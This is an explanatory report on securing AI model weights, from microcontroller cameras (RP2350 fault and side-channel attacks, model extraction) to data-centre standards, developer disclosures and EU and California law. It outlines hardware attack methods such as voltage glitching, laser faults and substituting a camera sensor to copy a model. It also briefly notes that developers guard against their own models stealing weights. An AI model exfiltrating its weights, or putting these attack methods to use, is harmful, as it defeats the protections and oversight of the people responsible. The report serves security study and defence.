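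The model is harder to place because the same attacker could copy it if it were in the Non-secure world. Moving it to the Secure world makes it safer but adds the code that runs it to the trusted computing base. On more powerful devices, protecting a model this way can also be slow. *Amulet* (2025) reports that one earlier scheme, Slalom, made an image model 14 times slower, and that another, DarkneTZ, protected only some of a model's layers.

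### The camera and the server compared

The server figures below are for a machine with eight accelerators that runs a trillion-parameter model. The service lives are typical values and vary widely.

| | Camera | AI server |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Anyone who buys, borrows or steals one | Data centre staff, suppliers and repairers |
| Cost per unit | About $1 for the main chip | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |
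| Memory | 520 KB, plus 2 MB of flash | About 1.5 TB of HBM, plus host memory |
| Tenants | One | One or many |
| Size of the secret | 250 KB of weights and a few short keys | About 1 TB of weights and a few short keys |
| Service life | Often ten years or more | About five years |
| Update path | The owner's internet connection or a USB cable | A management network run by administrators |
| Recovery | A spare firmware slot, then repair or replacement | A root-of-trust chip, spare parts and trained staff |

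The camera has only one tenant, so it needs no hypervisor and no clearing of data between customers. But its low price limits how much extra hardware it can include. A 50-cent security chip would raise the cost of its main electronics by almost half, but would add a negligible amount to the price of an AI server.

### What an attacker can do with the camera in hand

The flash chip is the easiest target because it doesn't authenticate reads. Anyone who connects to it directly can copy an unencrypted model without defeating secure boot. Encrypting the flash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The RP2354, which costs 20 cents more than the RP2350, has the flash inside the microcontroller's package, where it is harder to reach.

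Manufacturers also have to close the debug port, which engineers use to inspect a chip during development. *TinyML Security* (2024) warns that on a badly misconfigured device, an attacker could overwrite the firmware through a USB or debug connection.

Even a perfectly locked camera has to accept pictures, and an attacker can exploit this to copy the model it runs. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes an attack in which a second microcontroller takes the place of the camera sensor, supplies chosen pictures and records the model's answers. The attacker can then use the pictures and answers to train an imitation of the model. The sensor in the experiment ran at 30 pictures a second, which gives 2.6 million answers a day. An online service could suspend the attacker's account, but the camera's maker may never learn of the attack.

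Attackers can use voltage faults to bypass security checks. A signature check ends with an instruction that either continues or stops the boot process. A brief disturbance in the power supply can make the processor skip an instruction or misread a value, so it runs code with an invalid signature even though the cryptography still works.

The attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and each takes a second, the attacker succeeds in about three hours on average. If defeating a check requires two independent faults, the average rises to 100 million attempts, or about three years. Chipmakers therefore repeat important checks, add random delays and include detectors that halt the chip when its voltage is abnormal.

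### Five attacks on the RP2350

The RP2350 has all of these defences. CCC's *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches* calls it one of the first generally available microcontrollers with active protection against faults. Soon after launching the chip in August 2024, Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from its OTP memory. Nobody succeeded within a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

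Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes four winning entries and a fifth attack by Hextree, a security company Raspberry Pi had hired. All five required physical access.

| Attack by | What the attacker needed | What broke | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Control of the OTP memory's power | The chip misread its security settings and opened the debug port | New circuitry in the A4 version of the chip |
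| Marius Muench | Control of the supply voltage | The chip skipped an instruction and ran unsigned code | An OTP setting, or A4 |
| Kévin Courdesses | A custom laser and a chip with its back exposed | The signature check covered the wrong data | A4 |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | Two faults left OTP memory unlocked | Turning off the USB bootloader, or A4 |
| IOActive | A focused ion beam, used in chip laboratories | Stored bits became partly readable | Storing secrets differently |

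Cullen's attack defeated a safeguard that Raspberry Pi had added against power faults. The chip reads a known value close to each sensitive setting, and a wrong result means the power has failed. But when the power dropped, the memory kept returning the last value it had read, which was the known value. The check therefore passed, and the chip also used the known value in place of the real settings. That value allowed debugging when used as a setting.

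IOActive's method reveals only whether at least one of two neighbouring bits is 1. Raspberry Pi suggests storing each secret bit in two cells, for example 01 for a 0 and 10 for a 1. Every pair then contains exactly one 1, so all pairs look the same to the attacker. This doubles the space a secret needs. Because a refined attack might still distinguish the two cells, Raspberry Pi also recommends storing a longer block in this form and hashing it to produce the secret.

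Raspberry Pi released the A4 version of the chip in 2025, changing only some of its wiring layers. A4 blocks every attack in the table except IOActive's and works with existing software, but nobody can install it in a camera already sold with the older A2 chip. That camera has no remedy for Cullen's or Courdesses's attack. Turning off its USB bootloader blocks Hextree's, but the owner can then no longer repair damaged firmware over USB.

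### Attacks after the new chip

In 2026 Plin used a laser to reopen the debug port on an A4 chip and read a 128-bit test secret. The setting that disables debugging has eight copies, but software can override it through a register that lacks the same protection, and the laser changed bits in that register. A rescue reset then stopped the boot process before the firmware could lock the secret. The stored policy had to let Secure software read the secret in case the firmware needed it, so the debugger could read it too.

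The equipment cost about $250,000, and preparing the chip destroyed part of its package. Plin also calibrated the laser on the same chip before locking it. The experiment shows that the protection can fail, but not how easily the laser settings would transfer to a camera the attacker had just bought.

A cheaper attack might be to measure the chip's power use while it decrypts its firmware. Raspberry Pi had designed its AES software to resist this and offered another $20,000 to anyone who could defeat it. Tattikota and Immler (2026) report extracting the key in *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2*. They put the practical limit at five to ten million measurements, which take one or two days.

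The software splits each value into random parts so that power use at any moment should reveal nothing about the whole value. Tattikota and Immler attribute part of the leak to a shortcut in which many values share one of those parts. Using separate parts for each value would be stronger but would take more time and memory. Their result is unofficial because they refused to hand over their analysis software as the organisers required. They also tested an A2 chip after the organisers had removed some defences, and the test firmware signalled when AES was running, so an attack on a finished camera would probably be harder.

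The value of such an attack depends on what the cameras share. If they all use the same AES key, breaking one camera lets the attacker decrypt every later update. Giving each camera its own key prevents this, but the attacker still gets the model, which is identical in every camera. The private signing key should never be in the camera, so that even a complete break does not let the attacker sign updates for other people's cameras.

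A chip can also derive its own key without storing it. When memory cells receive power, tiny manufacturing differences make most of them settle at the same value each time, in a pattern unique to the chip. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi review this method in *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) and warn that temperature, voltage and ageing can flip some of the bits. The device therefore needs error correction to get the same key each time. The method protects the key while the power is off, but an attacker may still be able to steal the key while the chip is using it.

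### How often shipped models are unprotected

Most measurements come from phones, because researchers can download thousands of apps. The best-known figure, now old, comes from *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), which examined 46,753 Android apps and found that 41% of those with on-device models did not protect them at all. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), the 2020 study was also able to extract models from 66% of the apps that did use protection. If that rate held for every protected app, models could have been stolen from about 80% of the apps that had them.

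As on an ordinary server, encryption does not protect a model in use, so someone with full control of their own phone can copy the decrypted model as it reaches the program that runs it. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) explains this method, but the researchers did not need it for SafetyCore, Google's Android service for detecting sensitive images, because they could recover its model from stored files.

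However, extraction does not always work. *THEMIS* (2025) tried an established method on several apps with encrypted models and failed to recover nearly half of the models. Some apps used unfamiliar decryption functions, and some recovered models lacked the information needed to run them. This was a small pilot study, but it suggests that custom protection at least defeats automated tools.

*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports that 368 of 1,137 model files and bundles in Apple's own software, or 32%, contained readable weights. This does not show an improvement on the 41% from 2020, because the earlier study counted apps and the new one counts files, including copies for different devices. Some of the files also passed only a weak test for readable weights. Apple may not consider these weights secret.

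Changing a model on a phone can matter more to the owner than copying it. On a virtual iPhone with its protections removed, Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes of a model that predicts the owner's interactions. The change reversed the model's answer on seven of eight test inputs, and they saw no check of the weights while the model was in use. On an ordinary iPhone, the system files are read-only and the phone verifies them when it starts, so an attacker would first have to defeat those protections.

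### Nvidia's Jetson boards

Like servers, Nvidia's Jetson boards run Linux and have a GPU and gigabytes of memory, but manufacturers put them in robots, drones and smart cameras that strangers can reach. A Jetson therefore has the software flaws of a server and is also exposed to physical tampering.

Secure boot on Nvidia's Jetson starts from read-only code on the chip and uses keys stored in fuses, according to Nvidia's *Secure Boot*. Nvidia also offers disk encryption, rollback protection and a trusted execution environment. A company that builds a robot with Jetson has to turn secure boot on and burn the fuses itself. OE4T, a project that builds Linux for Jetson, warns that a mistake can leave the board permanently unable to start.

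In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) used voltage faults to bypass the entire boot security of the Tegra X2, a chip that Tesla had used in its Autopilot computer. They also extracted keys for later boot stages. The attack required physical access.

NVD's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026) describes a newer flaw that could let someone with physical access insert commands into an early stage of Linux start-up, without a voltage fault. According to ONEKEY's *Security Advisory Secure Boot Bypass on NVIDIA Jetson for Linux*, this bypasses secure boot on the Xavier, Orin and Thor series. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24154* lists the affected versions as 38.2 in the newest release line and those before 35.6.4 and 36.5 in two older ones. Unlike a flaw in the boot ROM, this one can be fixed by updating the software.

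Shared secrets are also a problem on Jetson. NVD's *CVE-2026-24148* records an insecure default that could expose encrypted data on boards with the same machine ID. Manufacturers often copy one finished disk image to many boards, so they need to check that each board creates its own identity and keys.

Encrypting memory is also harder on small accelerators. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a simulated server chip, which has 24 MB of internal memory, to an edge chip, which has 480 KB. Both keep most of a model in outside memory that an attacker might read or change. An 8-byte authentication code for every 64 bytes of data adds 12.5% to memory traffic, and earlier designs needed several AES circuits to encrypt data fast enough.

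SeDA uses one AES circuit and fewer codes, which reduced the performance overhead by about 12% in simulations of both chips. To save circuits, it encrypts the parts of a block with secret bit strings that differ from each other in the same way in every block. An attacker who knew some of the data could learn that difference and use it elsewhere, so the scheme needs independent review. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports better energy efficiency from a newer version. The paper's threat model still excludes power measurements, which an attacker who has the device could realistically take.

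### The embedded computers inside a server

An AI server contains its own embedded computers, such as BMCs and GPU security processors like Nvidia's FSP. Attackers have repeatedly taken over BMCs through the network. Muench, Cullen and colleagues point out in *Security through Transparency* that microcontrollers often serve as the root of trust for larger systems. A weakness in a cheap chip can therefore affect the security of a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

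AMD's EPYC server CPUs contain a small security processor that starts before the main cores. *faulTPM* (2023) describes an earlier attack in which a voltage fault made this processor accept a false root key. The attacker needed physical access and readily available parts, and could then replace the CPU's firmware with an altered version. AMD's confidential computing relies on the same processor, so such a fault can defeat protections that software on the host cannot break. Guards and locked racks make the attack much harder than on a doorbell, but they do not protect a server during delivery or repair.

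### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

A camera may remain in use after its maker stops updating it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products sold in the EU, and its requirements take effect at different times.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
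| 11 December 2027 | The full product rules apply |

If the camera's maker learns at 9:00 on Monday that attackers are using a flaw in its firmware, the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires it to send an early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday and a full notification by 9:00 on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident. Manufacturers submit these reports through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A laboratory attack like Plin's does not by itself trigger the duty to report, because nobody has used it against real devices.

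The full rules also require manufacturers to provide free security updates during a stated support period. AgentLab's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives the minimum as five years, although the act allows less for products with a shorter expected life. The period has to reflect how long people are likely to use the product, so a camera likely to be used for ten years should get longer support.

Cameras already in people's homes get less protection. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from the full rules unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. The reporting duty covers them regardless of age. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says manufacturers remain responsible for vulnerabilities throughout a product's operational life, but Addleshaw Goddard cites Commission guidance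 from July 2026 that limits that responsibility to the support period. After that period, a manufacturer that learns of an attack on an old camera must still report it but need not fix the flaw.

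## What standards require and what operators report

The Cyber Resilience Act sets fixed deadlines for camera makers, but companies that run large AI models mostly choose which security standard to follow. The standards for their servers are recent and partly unfinished.

### Four documents and one catalogue

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, each a short requirement with a code. Control IA-3, for example, requires devices to prove their identity before they connect. Many controls leave details blank, such as which devices they cover. An overlay fills in those details for one kind of system and adds guidance for it.

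| Document | Purpose | Status | Demands on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-234 | An overlay for supercomputers | Published | General controls, adapted to supercomputers |
| NIST SP 800-239 | An analysis of threats to AI data centres | Draft, July 2026 | Recommends hardware roots of trust and confidential computing |
| RAND's SL3 control set | Protecting weights from organised crime and insiders | Published August 2026 | Controls adapted from SP 800-53 |
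| SL5 Standard for AI Security | An overlay for models that leading states want to steal | Version 0.1, March 2026 | Detailed demands on accelerators, racks and buildings |

A private company can ignore all four unless a contract or a customer requires them. When RAND (2024) announced its five levels, it called them guidelines and warned against treating them as part of a compliance regime.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns one of those levels into a checklist of 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects that developers can introduce the controls step by step within six to 12 months.

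The SL5 draft is much less complete. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote it with help from a technical group of about 100 people. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the draft states that being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsement. Version 0.1 covers only work that has to start years in advance, so a developer that met all its requirements would still fall short of SL5. Later versions will build on Impact Level 6, a US defence department standard for cloud systems that hold classified information.

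SP 800-239 is at an even earlier stage. NIST plans to use it, together with SP 800-234, as the basis for future guidelines. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI data centres have no established security standards of their own. Besides zero trust and human approval, they recommend logging prompts and answers to catch customers who are copying a model. They also recommend designing data centres so that compliance checks run continuously. An ordinary audit examines a system at one moment, which does not suit software that changes every week.

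### How each document treats accelerator firmware

The differences are easiest to see in a single demand, that an accelerator should run only verified firmware.

SP 800-234 starts from NIST's moderate baseline, a standard selection of controls from the catalogue. The baseline includes a general control for detecting unauthorised changes to firmware (SI-7). The organisation chooses which firmware to check, so a supercomputer centre could meet the baseline without checking the firmware in its GPUs. More specific controls for verifying the boot process and protecting boot firmware are optional additions.

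Guo and Tomlinson count GPU firmware among the targets and recommend a hardware root of trust, but they set no test for whether it works. RAND's summary of the SL3 set does not single out firmware. The set comes from the same catalogue, so an operator can look up SI-7 there to see which components the control covers.

Thiergart and colleagues go furthest. For accelerators that hold protected weights, the SL5 draft spreads the demand over six controls:

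| Control | What it requires |
|---|---|
| SI-7(9) | The accelerator verifies its own start-up from a hardware root of trust and stores the measurements |
| SI-7(10) | It rejects firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even if an attacker fully controls the host |
| SI-7(15) | It also checks signatures on the programs it runs |
| IA-3 | It signs its measurements so that a remote machine can check them without trusting the host |
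| SA-4 | Purchase contracts specify these features |
| SR-5(2) | The buyer tests a sample of accelerators before accepting them |

The draft is this strict because firmware carries out the other protections. Someone who can change the firmware can turn off memory isolation, attestation and encryption.

### What would count as evidence

Nvidia designs its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs to run only firmware that it has signed, so on paper they come close to meeting the firmware part of this demand. To show that its own machines meet it in practice, an operator would need several kinds of evidence:

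1. The purchase contract names the feature, and the manufacturer's design documents explain how the chip enforces it.
2. Testers with full control of a host try to install unsigned firmware, firmware signed with the wrong key, and an old version with a known flaw. The accelerator rejects all three.
3. A machine outside the server regularly requests a fresh attestation report from every accelerator and compares it with the approved hashes.
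4. A log that nobody can secretly edit records each check, and an outside reviewer examines the log and repeats the tests.

The SL5 draft already calls for sample tests, continuous attestation and a tamper-evident log. The test with an old firmware version would strengthen it because signed firmware can be vulnerable. The outside review would also strengthen it because an operator has reasons to report a pass.

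Testing a sample works well for finding design faults, which all chips of the same model share, but poorly for finding tampering with a few chips. If an attacker altered 10 accelerators out of 100,000, a random sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including one of them. Attestation covers every accelerator but fails if a key has been stolen, so the operator also needs records of who held each accelerator between the factory and the rack.

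### What developers publish

Developers publish far less than this about their own systems. Most of their statements are promises or general descriptions:

| Developer | Kind of statement | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commitment | Protect the weights of certain models against most attackers, under its ASL-3 Security Standard |
| Anthropic | Claim of completion | In May 2025 it activated the standard and reported more than 100 security controls |
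| OpenAI | Commitment | Its 2025 Preparedness Framework requires stronger security, including outside audits, for models with "High" capabilities |
| OpenAI | Claim of completion | In July 2025 it reported access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outbound data and monitoring |
| Google DeepMind | Recommendation | Its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do |
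| xAI | Claim of completion | In August 2025 it claimed enough security to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information |

None of these statements gives enough detail for an outsider to check the firmware in a single server. OpenAI came closest to addressing the subject in May 2024, when it called for accelerators with their own cryptographic identity, so that weights could stay encrypted until they reached an authorised GPU. OpenAI was proposing this to the industry, not describing its own machines.

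Anthropic's standard is the easiest to compare with RAND's levels because it lists the attackers it covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list, which includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad methods without a particular target. The standard does not cover states that attack Anthropic with novel methods. It roughly matches SL3, with an important exception for insiders. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminals, but Anthropic narrowed its standard to exclude sophisticated insiders shortly before activating it in May 2025. Anthropic also said it expected to need a higher standard, able to withstand theft by states, if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

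A promise is easier to check when it has a date and a measure of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example from outside weight security. In February 2026 the company set a goal that by January 2027 it would find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme. It reported reaching the goal on 6 October 2026. Anthropic judged its own success, but readers at least know the goal and the deadline. A similar goal for firmware might be to attest, by a certain date, every accelerator that holds weights.

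Developers also now guard against the possibility that their own models will steal weights. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by models the company uses internally, alongside isolated test environments and reviews of code changes.

Incident reports can be more informative than descriptions of controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for using models. They then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic learned of it and closed it the same day.

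Anthropic says nobody took weights or reached its core networks, so the incident is consistent with its claims about weight security. But Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip, which is a reason to doubt that its monitoring at the time would have quickly noticed a slower, more careful intruder.

### Outside checks and estimates of current levels

Outside reviewers have mostly judged developers' written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored Anthropic 10% on setting measurable thresholds for protecting its models, because the company gave only a vague figure for the resources it would devote to security. A measurable threshold might be a less than 5% chance that a ten-person team with $1 million could steal the weights within a year. Even a perfect score would not show whether the company's servers match what its framework describes.

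There are few public estimates of how secure the servers are. In May 2024 RAND named seven priorities for developers, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and using confidential computing. It found that none was widespread, although developers could have introduced all of them within a year.

The most direct estimate comes from the Financial Times, which reported on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* describes the report, which relied on two unnamed people. Reuters could not verify it, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment.

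Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for a precise level, but the estimate is plausible because it broadly agrees with Anthropic's own claims, and neither account suggests protection against a determined state. The estimate also casts some doubt on RAND's timetable of six to 12 months. If leading developers had still not clearly passed SL3 two and a half years after RAND described it, either the timetable is optimistic or they have given the work a low priority.

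Better estimates would require access to developers' internal systems. On the day of the report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to be given this access so they could assess developers' models and safety measures. Such checks could follow the example of the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, whose enforcement of security standards RAND has studied.

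### Legal duties in California and the EU

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most compute-intensive models to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no security level and does not mention firmware, so how much protection a developer must provide depends on what it writes in its framework.

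Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A spy agency could therefore copy a model and use it quietly without triggering that part of the law. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a broader definition that would include any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights and any malicious change to them.

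The EU goes into more technical detail. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers a way to demonstrate compliance. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to:

- name the attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state
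- keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights
- encrypt weights in storage and in transit
- decrypt them only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off
- use confidential computing with attested hardware, where appropriate
- report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days

The code comes closer than anything else in either jurisdiction to requiring verified accelerator firmware, because attestation normally covers firmware. But the phrase "where appropriate" is open to interpretation, and signatories may use other measures that achieve the same goal.

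### Can companies reach SL5 without a government?

The two most detailed plans for SL5 give governments different roles. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and work common to all of them. It would protect AI systems from the overwhelming majority of attackers, and give the US government and companies the option of full SL5 if it became strategically important. The SL5 Task Force, which has government staff among its advisers, instead wants developers to prepare the option themselves.

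The main dispute is over how to vet employees. The Task Force's draft sorts them into five levels of sensitivity. All employees complete a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and those at the top level are screened again every 13 months. But a company can check the answers only against sources legally open to private employers. An intelligence agency may know that an applicant has met a foreign spy, while the company has no way to find out. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest approximation the private sector can manage, and leave open whether it is enough.

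Hiring can fill part of the gap. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI developers have recruited from US intelligence and that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA. Former officers bring experience of how states spy, but not their old agency's files or legal powers.

Equipment is a smaller obstacle. The draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Companies can buy devices that meet the draft's minimum standard, but devices with the stronger certification from the US National Security Agency (NSA) are available only to the government and its contractors.

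RAND's August 2026 design for facilities that only run finished models supports the more optimistic view because it relies on proven technology, but it doesn't settle the argument because a secure building still needs trustworthy staff. Companies can probably develop most of the hardware and software for SL5 without government help, if chipmakers cooperate. The case for government help is strongest in vetting staff and warning companies about particular spies.

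### Lead times for chips and buildings

Neither route is quick. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. That six-month target is realistic only if the right chips and buildings already exist.

A chipmaker has to include security features before tapeout, when it sends the finished design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that these features take years to develop and that buyers cannot influence a design after tapeout. A developer that wants its 2028 accelerators to be able to shut out their own host therefore has to agree on this with manufacturers during the design stage. Developers can restrict existing accelerators to a few checked programs without the manufacturer's help, but this does not add the missing hardware.

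Possible weaknesses in current cryptography add to the risk of choosing too early. In December 2026 the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other US officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread. If the threat extends to the RSA signatures that Nvidia's Hopper GPUs use when they start, chips whose read-only code can check only such signatures could not switch to a safer method.

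Buildings are also hard to change later. The SL5 draft adapts US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling have to form a continuous barrier, without windows unless safety codes require them. Builders have to include radio shielding from the start, as far as possible, and the shielded racks have to cut the power of stray signals by a factor of ten billion. A government facility would need an official's approval, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site manager approves the building, so this step also lacks an outside check.

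The schedule may already be too slow. The Task Force designed SL5 mainly for a developer whose models are close to automating AI research. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive has said AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. If either forecast is right, the models that most need SL5 could arrive before the chips and buildings it requires.
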